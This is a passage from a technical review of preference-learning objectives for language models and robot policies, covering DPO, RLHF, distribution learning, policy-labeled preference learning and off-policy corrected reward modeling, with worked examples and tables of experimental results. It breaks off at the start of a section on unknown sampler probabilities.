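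A deterministic model is sometimes fine. Someone who asks how long to boil an egg loses nothing if the model always gives the best answer. The harm is clearer where people legitimately differ. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider two responses that 51% and 49% of people prefer. A learner that only maximises reward always gives the first. The paper shows that the KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent this, because it passes on the reference model's bias, and that in extreme cases the learner ignores the minority view entirely, even with a perfect reward model. In its example, a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish needs to know whether customers split 90–10 or 20–80.

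Yun and colleagues criticize RLHF more strongly in the first version of their paper than in the current one. In the first abstract, they wrote that the RLHF objective "lacks theoretical justification and incentivizes degenerate, deterministic solutions", and that DPO inherits the fault. In the current abstract, they say only that existing theories fail to justify RLHF, and they offer their own justification, since one of their new objectives is RLHF with a small correction. They also claim to explain why RLHF usually outperforms DPO. They keep the dilemma about $\beta$ in the introduction.

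### What a label reveals

The framework rests on one assumption about the annotator:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma}}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)^{\gamma} + \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)^{\gamma}}$$

Here $\pi^*$ is still the model that training should recover, but it is no longer defined as the optimum of the RLHF objective for a given reward. Instead, the reward is a function of $\pi^*$. Preferences follow a Bradley–Terry model whose hidden score is $\gamma \log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, where the positive number $\gamma$ sets how strongly a difference in probability affects the labels. With $\gamma = 1$, a response three times as probable as its rival wins 75% of comparisons, and with $\gamma = 0.5$ it wins 63%.

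With $\gamma = 1$, the preference rates in the three-response example imply a different target from DPO's:

| Response | Reference model | DPO's target, $\beta = 1$ | Distribution-learning target, $\gamma = 1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

Both targets reproduce the labels exactly. Under Yun and colleagues' assumption, a 73% preference for B over A means that the ideal model gives B 2.7 times as often as A. Under DPO's, it means that the ideal model raises B's probability, relative to the reference model, 2.7 times as much as it raises A's. Since the reference model gives B only half as often as A, the ratio in DPO's target is 1.36. Dumoulin and colleagues had already worked out the general relation. If annotators behave as in the formula above with $\gamma = 1$, DPO converges to

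$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \pi^*(y \mid x)^{1/\beta}$$

Multiplying the table's second and fourth columns and rescaling gives the third. But if annotators judge only how much a response improves on the reference model, DPO recovers their ideal model exactly. Dumoulin and colleagues conclude that whether the learner reaches the annotator's distribution depends as much on assumptions about the annotator as on the algorithm.

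Tuning $\beta$ can't remove the difference, because the distribution-learning target has the same ratio between C and B as between B and A, and no RLHF optimum with this reference model does. The RLHF optimum can come close, though, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it is 0.07, 0.27, 0.66.

The labels don't determine $\gamma$ either. The same preference rates imply a target of 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 with $\gamma = 0.5$ and 0.19, 0.31, 0.51 with $\gamma = 2$. More generally, if preferences over a finite set of responses fit Bradley–Terry with scores $r^*$, the assumption holds for any $\gamma$ when $\pi^*$ is defined as proportional to $e^{r^*/\gamma}$. No set of comparisons could refute the assumption without also refuting Bradley–Terry, so it adds only a decision about which model to treat as ideal.

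Yun and colleagues anticipate the objection that their assumption is too strong. They reply that the Bradley–Terry half is conventional, and that the link between preferences and the target model only makes explicit what other methods leave implicit. This answers the objection well, but it weakens their own complaint about circularity. Their proof of convergence to $\pi^*$ is useful only to someone who accepts that the labels came from $\pi^*$ in the way they describe, just as earlier proofs of convergence to the RLHF optimum are useful only to someone who wants that optimum.

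### Three objectives from one assumption

*Preference maximum likelihood*, or PMLE, chooses the learner that makes the recorded labels most probable under the formula:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PMLE}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \gamma \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\big]$$

In practice they add a penalty, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$. DPO has the same logistic form, but it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities inside the score and has no separate penalty. If the reference model gave every response the same probability, DPO's loss would be identical to their loss without the penalty, with $\gamma$ in the role of DPO's $\beta$.

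DPO's loss starts at 0.69 on every pair, whereas PMLE's varies. In the egg example, where the initial log-probabilities are −12 and −60, PMLE with $\gamma = 0.01$ starts by predicting a 62% preference for the short answer. Its loss is 0.48 if the annotator prefers the short answer and 0.96 if the annotator prefers the paragraph. PMLE therefore accounts for one part of the relation between the learner and its data, the probability the learner already assigns to each response. But it contains no $\mu$, so a response the learner wrote has the same effect as an equally probable one from an unrelated model.

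The separate penalty guards against the degenerate solutions that Fisch and colleagues found for DPO, but it is less convenient because the learner has to generate text during training.

*Preference distillation* first fits a reward model $r_\phi$ in the usual way. Under the assumption, $r_\phi$ estimates $\gamma \log \pi^*$ up to a constant, so it can predict how often annotators would prefer one response to another, including for pairs nobody has labelled. Call the predicted rate $\hat{q} = \sigma(r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2))$, and let $q_\theta$ be the rate that the formula gives when the learner takes the place of $\pi^*$. Training minimises

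$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\hat{q}\log q_\theta + (1 - \hat{q})\log(1 - q_\theta)\big]$$

The nearest existing method is REBEL, which also trains the learner on differences in reward. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - \eta\,\big[r_\phi(x, y_1) - r_\phi(x, y_2)\big]\right)^{2}\right]$$

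where $\eta$ scales the rewards. Fisch and colleagues' reward distillation has the same squared form. Yun and colleagues drop the reference model's terms and object that nothing in the statistics of the problem favours squared error over, for example, absolute error. The choice matters most for lopsided pairs. Suppose the reward model's gap is 5 and the learner's is 10. The squared error is 25, although the two gaps correspond to preference rates of 99.3% and 99.995%. A pair with gaps of 0 and 1 has a squared error of only 1, although the rates are 50% and 73%. In the distillation loss, the first mismatch counts for less than a quarter as much as the second.

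*Reverse KL minimisation* trains the learner to minimise its divergence from the target, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Nobody can compute the $\log \pi^*$ inside this divergence, but $r_\phi / \gamma$ estimates it up to a constant that doesn't depend on the response, so the constant has no effect on the optimum. Substituting, multiplying by $-\gamma$ and adding the usual penalty gives an objective to maximise:

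$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] + \gamma H(\pi_\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log \pi_\theta$, which is high when the learner spreads its probability over many responses. Without the entropy term, the objective is the same as in RLHF. A year earlier, Xiao and colleagues reached the same combination of reward and entropy, with $\gamma = 1$ and no KL penalty, by looking for a regulariser that would make the learner's response frequencies match the reward model's preferences.

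Under its own assumptions, the correction solves the dilemma about $\beta$. The KL penalty can shrink to zero with $\pi^*$ still the optimum, because the entropy term prevents collapse onto one response. Yun and colleagues checked this in a toy setting with ten prompts and ten possible responses, generating labels from their own formula with $\gamma = 0.5$. They varied the dataset from 32 to 65,536 comparisons and retuned $\beta$ at each size. Reverse KL converged to the target, but RLHF did not. Because the labels came from the formula, the experiment confirms the algebra but does not test the assumption about annotators.

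While $\beta$ is positive, the optimum is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\beta/(\beta + \gamma)}\; e^{r(x, y)/(\beta + \gamma)}$$

so the reference model still counts, but less. In the three-response example with $\beta = \gamma = 1$, the optimum is 0.31, 0.36, 0.34. RLHF with a penalty weight of 2, which scales the rewards in the same way, gives 0.44, 0.36, 0.20. In their summarisation experiments, however, Yun and colleagues set the KL weight to 0.05 and the entropy weight to 0.01, which leaves the reference model with an exponent of 0.83, where RLHF gives it 1. The correction is small as well as minor.

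### How fast the learner approaches the target

All three objectives come with a bound on the error after $n$ comparisons. The bound for PMLE, without the KL penalty, is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat{\pi})\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{C_\Pi}{\gamma^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\hat{\pi}$ is the trained learner and $\Pi$ is the finite set of models it could have become. The bound holds with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Distillation has a bound of the same form. Both require realizability, so $\pi^*$ must belong to $\Pi$.

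$C_\Pi$ measures coverage. It is the smallest number such that, for every model in $\Pi$, the average squared error of the model's scores on the target's responses is at most $C_\Pi$ times the average on the sampler's responses. In the three-response example, the target gives C 67% of the time. A sampler that writes C 10% of the time has a $C_\Pi$ of at most 6.7, and one that writes it 60% of the time has a $C_\Pi$ of at most 1.1. If the sampler never writes C, $C_\Pi$ is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. In the theory, who writes the responses therefore affects how much data training needs, but not the target.

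The proof starts from the fact that a maximum-likelihood fit predicts preference rates on pairs from the sampler with a squared error of at most $4\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$. Inverting the logistic function turns accurate rates into accurate score gaps, and the coverage coefficient extends that accuracy to the responses the target would give. The last step converts squared errors in log-probability into a KL divergence. Earlier work by Agarwal and colleagues took a square root at this step, which would have led to a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$. Yun and colleagues avoid the square root, so halving the bound takes twice as many comparisons instead of four times as many.

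For reverse KL the bound splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \hat{\pi})\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{n}\left[\,\ln\frac{|\Pi|}{\delta} \;+\; \frac{C_{\mathcal{R}}}{\gamma^2}\,\ln\frac{|\mathcal{R}|}{\delta}\,\right]$$

$\mathcal{R}$ is the set of possible reward models, and $C_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the coverage coefficient for that set alone. Poor coverage now increases only the term for learning the reward model. The term for the learner's much larger family $\Pi$ has no coverage coefficient, because the learner trains on its own responses. Distillation also uses a reward model, but in the version they analyse, the learner still trains on the sampler's responses, so a coverage coefficient appears a second time. They show that each direction of the KL divergence bounds the other up to a constant, so the direction doesn't explain the advantage.

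Yun and colleagues present this as the first theoretical confirmation that RLHF-like methods outperform DPO-like ones. That claim is somewhat too strong, because the theorems compare two upper bounds, and PMLE's true error may be far below its bound. The advantage also depends on the reward models forming a simpler family than the learners. Yun and colleagues envisage a reward model that is a shallow network on top of a frozen language model, but in their summarisation experiments they fine-tuned the supervised model itself with a new output layer. The proof also assumes that reinforcement learning finds the exact optimum, which may not hold in practice. Kim and Yun studied the role of coverage further in their later work on on-policy preference learning.

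The hidden constants in the bounds grow exponentially with $R$, a limit on how far a model's log-probability for any response can stray from its average over the sampler's responses. The constant in PMLE's bound already exceeds $10^{17}$ at $R = 5$, where no response can be more than about 22,000 times as probable as another, a far narrower range than real language models have. Yun and colleagues acknowledge the exponential dependence and suggest that a KL penalty towards a good reference model might remove it. For now, the bounds describe how error shrinks with more data but give no usable estimate of how many comparisons a developer needs.

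### Summaries and chat

For the main experiments they trained Pythia models of several sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using the TL;DR dataset, and GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each model won, with every established method above its new counterpart:

| Method | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 45.0 | 50.6 | 55.6 |
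| PMLE | 46.0 | 48.6 | 59.0 |
| REBEL | 59.5 | 70.1 | 82.5 |
| Preference distillation | 62.5 | 75.8 | 83.9 |
| RLHF | 60.0 | 74.0 | 82.0 |
| Reverse KL | 61.5 | 74.6 | 84.0 |

The new objective does better in eight of the nine pairings, but most of the margins are small. Yun and colleagues report 600 comparisons per model, which gives a win rate near 83% a standard error of about 1.5 points. Each of the gains at 6.9 billion parameters (3.4, 1.4 and 2.0 points) could therefore be due to chance. The consistency across pairings is better evidence than any single result.

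The gap between families is much larger. At 6.9 billion parameters, the better of DPO and PMLE, the two methods without a reward model, trails the worst of the other four by 23 points. That fits the theory, but the families also differ in other ways. DPO took about 3 hours on four A100 processors and PMLE about 6, while the other four took about two and a half days. DPO and PMLE made a single pass over their data, and the others made roughly eight and a half. In these runs, distillation also followed REBEL's code and drew its responses from the current learner rather than from the sampler used in the theorem. Changing the assumed link between labels and target accounts for very little of the 23-point gap.

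The theory treats $\gamma$ as a property of the annotators, yet the experiments set it to 0.01 for PMLE and 0.1 for distillation, even though both methods used labels from the same annotators. Tuning $\gamma$ separately for each method is unremarkable, but the two values can't both be correct descriptions of the annotators. The choice of $\gamma$ also complicates the comparison with REBEL, whose scale $\eta$ corresponds to $1/\gamma$. REBEL used $\eta = 1$ and distillation used the equivalent of $\eta = 10$, so the two methods differed in the strength of the reward signal as well as in the loss.

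They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on general chat data with REBEL and with distillation. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge model compares answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the length-corrected win rate was 30.5% for the starting model, 31.3% for REBEL and 32.6% for distillation. On MT-Bench, which scores answers out of ten, the order reversed, with 8.10 for the starting model, 7.89 for REBEL and 7.79 for distillation. Averages over six academic benchmarks stayed between 68.1 and 68.3, so neither method damaged the model's other abilities.

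### Should equally good answers be equally probable?

If annotators split evenly between two responses, the formula requires the ideal model to produce both with the same probability. This holds for every value of $\gamma$, so tuning $\gamma$ can't change it.

Length is the obvious difficulty. A language model's probability for a response is the product of its probabilities for each token, so long responses are almost always less probable than short ones. Dumoulin and colleagues trained a small model only on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens, then used its probabilities to generate synthetic preferences with $\gamma = 1$. The model hardly ever generated sentences of 20 tokens or fewer, yet the preferences favoured them over sentences of 30 or more tokens 97% of the time. Real preference datasets, by contrast, slightly favour longer responses.

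They fix this by raising each probability to the power $1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens, so that the annotator compares average probabilities per token. The synthetic annotator then preferred the short sentences only 5% of the time. This in effect replaces the constant exponent $\gamma$ with one that shrinks as responses get longer. For a summary of 53 tokens, the maximum in Yun and colleagues' experiments, $1/|y|$ is about 0.02, which is close to the value of $\gamma$ they chose for PMLE. A small constant $\gamma$ may therefore partly substitute for length normalisation when all the responses are about equally long, but it would work less well on chat data, where one answer may be ten times as long as another.

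Length normalisation doesn't correct for the number of ways an answer can be worded. For example, suppose there are two pieces of advice about boiling an egg, and the better one has a single natural wording while the worse one has nine. Annotators prefer the better advice 73% of the time, whichever wording of the other they see. With $\gamma = 1$, the ideal model gives the better advice 2.7 times as often as each of the nine wordings, so it gives the worse advice 77% of the time in total. DPO's target doesn't have this problem if the reference model gives the two pieces of advice equal probability and divides the worse one's share among its nine wordings. With $\beta = 1$, the better advice then gets 73%, because the reference probabilities already account for the number of wordings and DPO's labels only adjust them. This is a substantial argument for scoring responses relative to a reference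 model, and *Beyond RLHF* contains no answer to it.

Nonsense raises the same problem on a larger scale. Of the roughly $10^{94}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, suppose that $10^{20}$ are sensible answers to some prompt. For the ideal model to be sensible most of the time, each sensible answer must be about $10^{74}$ times as probable as a typical nonsense string. With $\gamma = 1$, annotators would have to choose the nonsense less than once in $10^{74}$ comparisons, but people make mistakes far more often than that. With $\gamma = 0.01$, they need only prefer the sensible string 85% of the time. But then an answer preferred to another sensible answer 73% of the time is about $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other, and the target is practically deterministic again. The choice of $\gamma$ begins to resemble the dilemma about $\beta$.

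In practice, the experiments still rely on the reference model. Yun and colleagues keep a KL penalty in their summarisation experiments, although their theory sets it to zero. Xiao and colleagues had numerical problems when they applied their entropy term to real text, so they restricted the target to responses that resemble natural language. With that restriction, the divergence between the learner's response frequencies and the reward model's preferences was 1.57 for Llama-2-7B, compared with 2.23 under standard RLHF, and 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, compared with 1.16.

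Whether a model should match preference frequencies depends on the prompt. For the restaurant's question, a model that reproduces the split among customers is informative. But if 90% of annotators prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one, and those are the only two options, a model that matches them with $\gamma = 1$ gives the wrong answer one time in ten. A smaller $\gamma$ makes that error rarer but distorts the split among the restaurant's customers. Recovering a density from comparisons is more natural when the density itself is of interest, as in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), which applies the idea to representing human beliefs.

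The assumption also describes a single annotator. Dumoulin and colleagues imagine one person who likes iced coffee and another who likes hot coffee, with a dataset that doesn't record who gave which label. If each person strongly prefers the temperature nearer their own favourite, all comparisons among iced, lukewarm and hot coffee split about evenly, and the fitted distribution gives lukewarm coffee a probability of about one third, even though both people dislike it. They found the same effect in language models. After training on mixed labels from one synthetic annotator who liked short sentences and one who liked long ones, the learner wrote far more medium-length sentences than either annotator's model did. They separated the two coffee drinkers' preferences without knowing who had labelled what, but the same technique failed on the language task. RLHF and DPO share this weakness because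 both fit one set of scores to several people.

### Density ratios without a new target

Dumoulin and colleagues had most of the parts of the distribution-learning framework in 2023. They showed that fitting a reward model is a way of estimating the annotator's distribution, and they analysed a family of assumptions in which the annotator's score for a response is $f(y) \log \pi^*(y) + g(y)$, with $f$ always positive. Setting $f = \gamma$ and $g = 0$ gives Yun and colleagues' assumption, $f = 1/|y|$ gives the length-normalised one, and $f = \beta$ with $g = -\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives DPO's. If the learner's loss assumes the same $f$ and $g$ as the annotator's score, its optimum is $\pi^*$. Yun and colleagues add finite-data bounds and the two objectives that use a reward model.

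Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, take the probabilistic view in another direction. They keep DPO's target and change the loss. DPO's optimum satisfies

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{p^*(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)}{p^*(y_l \succ y_w \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

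and these ratios, as in the three-response example, determine the model completely. Leaving out the reference model's ratio and writing $\gamma$ for $\beta$ turns the equation into Yun and colleagues' assumption.

Kim, Bae and colleagues estimate a ratio using Bregman divergences, which measure how far a convex function lies above its tangent line. Each choice of convex function gives a different loss, and DPO's is one of them. A sufficiently flexible learner has the same optimum under all of them, but a real learner may not, because the losses weight the same pair differently. DPO's update has a weight of 0.38 when the winner's implicit reward exceeds the loser's by 0.5, and 0.05 when the gap is 3. Under the least-squares loss, the weight rises from 4 to 40 over the same range, so the pairs that the learner already separates well dominate the update. With one label per pair, that could make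 overconfidence worse.

Kim, Bae and colleagues recommend a version that rescales these weights. In dialogue experiments with Pythia 2.8B, losses from the family improved on DPO in both win rate and diversity, whereas earlier generalisations of DPO improved one but worsened the other. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the family's losses reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against the 32.6% that Yun and colleagues report for preference distillation from the same starting model. The training recipes differ in more than the loss, so we can't use these figures to rank the two targets, but there is no sign in them that DPO's target limited the learner.

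## Recording which policy wrote each response

Distribution learning changes what a label implies about the target model, but its preference-likelihood loss leaves out the policy that sampled the responses. Some researchers include that policy, arguing that the same label can mean different things depending on which policy was acting. Others who include it accept the usual meaning of a label, but argue that a model too limited to fit every comparison should concentrate on comparisons between responses the learner would now produce.

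### Likelihood mismatch

*Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (Cho, Ju and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robot control, bases its argument on what preference labels mean. An annotator compares two segments (short recordings of a robot's states and actions). The sampler is the policy that controlled the robot. How well an action turns out depends partly on chance and partly on what the policy does next.

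Their example has two states, $s_1$ and $s_2$. An optimal policy does best by going to $s_1$, where it earns 20, while a poor policy does better by going to $s_2$, where it earns 10. To complete the example, suppose the poor policy would earn nothing from $s_1$ and the optimal policy would also earn 10 from $s_2$. For a robot arm lifting a cup, $s_1$ might be a grip on the handle, which takes skill to use, and $s_2$ might be a grip on the rim.

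The labels then favour the handle in segments from the optimal policy and the rim in segments from the poor policy. If the dataset doesn't record which policy produced each segment, and training assumes that an optimal policy produced them all, these labels contradict each other. Chance is the only remaining explanation, so the handle seems to yield 20 sometimes and nothing at other times. If 70% of the data come from the poor policy, the handle seems to be worth 6 on average, and the learner chooses the rim. Cho and colleagues call this error likelihood mismatch.

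### Optimal advantage and regret

Let $Q^{\mu}(s, a)$ be the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and letting policy $\mu$ act from then on, and let $V^{\pi^*}(s)$ be the total to expect if the optimal policy acts from $s$. One can then score an action in two ways:

$$\text{optimal advantage} = Q^{\pi^*}(s, a) - V^{\pi^*}(s), \qquad \text{negative regret} = Q^{\mu}(s, a) - V^{\pi^*}(s)$$

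The optimal advantage measures how good the action would be if an optimal policy took over afterwards. Regret measures how much is lost when the actual sampler carries on, so it is the only one of the two that contains $\mu$. In the cup example, $V^{\pi^*}$ is 20 at the start:

| Sampler | Grip | Reward | Optimal advantage | Negative regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimal | Handle | 20 | 0 | 0 |
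| Optimal | Rim | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| Poor | Handle | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| Poor | Rim | 10 | −10 | −10 |

The optimal advantage ranks the handle first regardless of which policy was acting, so the poor policy's labels look like mistakes. Negative regret matches the labels' ranking of the grips for both policies, using a single set of rewards.

Hejna and colleagues introduced contrastive preference learning (CPL) in 2023. CPL uses the optimal advantage, and they described this as a regret-based model. Cho and colleagues object that the optimal advantage and regret are equal only if the sampler is optimal. If the optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, weighted by $\alpha$, the optimal advantage equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$. CPL puts the learner in place of $\pi^*$, which gives a loss that needs no reward model, much as in DPO.

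Policy-labeled preference learning (PPL) needs a similar identity for regret. Cho and colleagues prove that

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s, a) - Q^{\mu}(s, a) = \alpha\,\bar{D}(\mu \,\|\, \pi^*;\, s, a)$$

where $\bar{D}$ adds up the KL divergence between the sampler and the optimal policy at every later step, averaged over the ways the sampler might continue. The score of a segment $\zeta$ and the loss are then

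$$S_\theta(\zeta, \mu) = \alpha \sum_t \big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \bar{D}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_\theta;\, s_t, a_t)\big]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(S_\theta(\zeta_w, \mu_w) - S_\theta(\zeta_l, \mu_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu_w$ and $\mu_l$ are the policies that produced the winning and losing segments. The $\log \pi_\theta$ terms, which are the only ones in CPL, make the winner's actions more probable and the loser's less probable. The $\bar{D}$ terms move the learner towards the winner's policy and away from the loser's. They also change the size of the update. If the winner's policy is very unlike the learner, $\bar{D}$ is large and the loss gives the win a low probability, so the correction is stronger. Part of that correction moves the learner towards the winner's policy, which may be a poor one that was compared with something worse.

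Computing $\bar{D}$ exactly would mean running the sampler onwards from every step. Cho and colleagues instead treat the next $L$ recorded actions as a single continuation and average $\log \mu(a) - \log \pi_\theta(a)$ over them. With $L = 0$, the loss is the same as CPL's. They note that the framework reduces to DPO if the reference model produced every segment. On this view, DPO already assumes that the reference model is the sampler.

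### Robot arms with one sampler and with several

The experiments use six simulated robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark. The homogeneous datasets come from policies that succeed about half the time, and the heterogeneous ones add policies that succeed about 20% of the time. In the dense versions the dataset compares all pairs of segments, and in the sparse versions each segment appears in one comparison. Averaged over the six tasks, the success rates in percent were:

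| Dataset | Imitating winners | P-IQL | CPL | PPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homogeneous, dense | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| Homogeneous, sparse | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Heterogeneous, dense | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Heterogeneous, sparse | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

PPL beat CPL on all six tasks in both the dense and sparse heterogeneous datasets. The largest gap was in picking objects from a bin, where PPL succeeded 83.8% of the time on sparse data and CPL 18.0%. P-IQL fits a reward model to the comparisons and then trains a policy on it, without using information about which policy generated the data. PPL beat P-IQL on four of the six tasks with dense heterogeneous data and three with sparse, using about 6% as many parameters.

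PPL already led CPL by 17 to 21 points on homogeneous data, where there is little mixing of samplers, and mixing raised the lead only to between 23 and 26. This suggests that mixed samplers were not the main problem. In an ablation, Cho and colleagues replaced the true policy labels with pseudo-labels, which assign probability 1 to every action the sampler took. Pseudo-labels contain no information about the sampler beyond the segment itself, yet on homogeneous data they lowered performance only slightly. They make most actions count about twice, once directly and once in the look-ahead averages of earlier steps, so the loss comes close to CPL's with the score doubled. Much of the lead on homogeneous data may therefore come from a stronger training signal. On heterogeneous data, the pseudo-labels did much worse than the true labels, which is the paper's best evidence that knowing the sampler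 helps.

PPL's lead over CPL almost disappears on the datasets from the original CPL work. PPL averaged 65% on the dense version and 63% on the sparse one, while CPL averaged 64% and 62% when Cho and colleagues reran it. Cho and colleagues' own datasets also include what happens after a robot succeeds, and may have noisier labels.

The labels for these segments came from the value estimates of a simulated policy that always succeeds, not from people. Such a policy's critic would normally estimate $Q^{\pi^*}$, but the regret model needs $Q^{\mu}$, so the labels may not follow the pattern PPL assumes. These experiments also don't test whether human annotators judge by regret.

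### From robots to text

Cho and colleagues contrast robotics with language model training, where a prompt and a response fully determine the result. In their formula, if a whole response is one action and nothing follows it, $\bar{D}$ has no later steps to add up. The score is then $\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which doesn't depend on the sampler, and the loss is the same as Yun and colleagues' preference likelihood with $\alpha$ in place of $\gamma$. Dividing the response into tokens makes no difference as long as the annotator reads all of it, because nothing then depends on what the sampler would have written next. Likelihood mismatch is therefore no reason to record which policy wrote finished answers about boiling eggs.

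Agents that use tools are closer to robots. A search may return different pages on different days, and a website may be down. The identities above, without discounting, split the total reward of a complete transcript into three parts:

$$\sum_t r_t = V^{\pi^*}(s_0) + \alpha \sum_t \log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) + \sum_t \big(V^{\pi^*}(s_{t+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^{\pi^*}(s_{t+1})]\big)$$

Two transcripts that answer the same prompt share the starting value, so it cancels when they are compared. The last sum measures luck, or how much better or worse the tool results were than expected. It is zero if tools always return the same result for the same call, and a loss built only from action probabilities is then still correct over many turns. When results vary, a careless agent can win a comparison because nothing happened to go wrong, and a loss without the luck term rewards that carelessness.

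Recording the sampler would help more when annotators judge part of a transcript, or when training has to assign credit to an early decision, though it wouldn't reveal how lucky a particular run was. For example, a coding agent might choose between rewriting a module and patching it. A rewrite usually works for a strong agent but usually breaks tests for a weak one, so a strong learner trained on pooled data could learn to avoid rewrites. This is the same problem as in the cup example, and it can arise even if the tools are perfectly predictable. A developer who runs the agents can record their identities with little effort, but experiments on robot arms can't show how large the benefit would be.

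### Refitting the reward model as the learner moves

The other argument for including the sampler applies to ordinary text. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, examine overoptimization, a familiar failure of RLHF in which the reward model's scores keep rising while the quality of the responses stagnates or falls. They attribute it to the learner moving further from the supervised model that wrote the compared responses.

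Their argument assumes that no setting of the reward model's parameters reproduces the true scores. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then converges to the best approximation on pairs from the sampler, but the learner needs the best approximation on pairs it would write itself. The two usually differ after the learner's first update, and more data from the sampler can't remove the difference. The reward model is therefore an inconsistent estimator of the one the learner needs, and the direction of each update is generally inconsistent too. Even with unlimited data and training, RLHF may not reach the optimal policy. This doesn't contradict the defence of the standard objectives, because that defence assumes realizability.

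The remedy is importance weighting, a standard statistical method for using data from one distribution to estimate an average over another. It multiplies the loss on each pair by how much more often the learner would produce the pair than the sampler did:

$$w(x, y_w, y_l) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\mu(y_w \mid x)\,\mu(y_l \mid x)}$$

The annotator's preference rate would appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel out, so the correction needs no new responses or labels.

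For example, take three answers about eggs, a line (A), a paragraph (B) and a page (C), with true scores of 0, 2 and 1. Suppose the reward model can only add or subtract a fixed amount for each increase in length. The sampler writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so most pairs of different answers compare A with B, and the best fit adds 0.93 per increase. Training on that reward shifts the learner's probabilities to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Most of its own pairs of different answers would now compare B with C, where the longer answer is worse. The importance weights are 0.17 for A–B pairs, 1 for A–C and 6 for B–C. Refitting with these weights changes the amount per increase from 0.93 to −0.02, so the reward model no longer favors longer answers.

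Refitting after every update would cost too much, so Ackermann and colleagues do it after every 100,000 training samples. At each refit they also make the current learner the new reference model for the KL penalty, on the ground that the reward model is now accurate near the current learner. An 8-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human annotators and also judged the results. On Reddit summaries, these percentages beat the dataset's reference summaries:

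| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 43.7 | 76.1 | 64.8 | 70.3 |
| Standard RLHF | 62.9 | 80.5 | 47.3 | 64.9 |
| Corrected, three stages | 73.6 | 89.6 | 75.4 | 79.8 |

The gains on short chatbot answers were smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia 1B and from 66.1% to 69.5% for Qwen. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, Pythia 1B's win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%. The correction increased training time from 549 to 653 minutes.

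The weights may account for only a small part of the improvement. In an ablation with Pythia 1B, standard RLHF won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the reference model for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. Each figure comes from a single run, and three runs of standard RLHF on the same task had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. However, simply weakening the KL penalty didn't match the full method.

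### When nobody knows the sampler's probabilities

Computing the weights requires $\mu(y \mid x)$ for every recorded response, as Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge. A developer who generated the data with a known model can compute this probability, but many public datasets don't allow it. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, give the example of UltraFeedback, whose responses come from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, a proprietary model for which the necessary probabilities are not disclosed.

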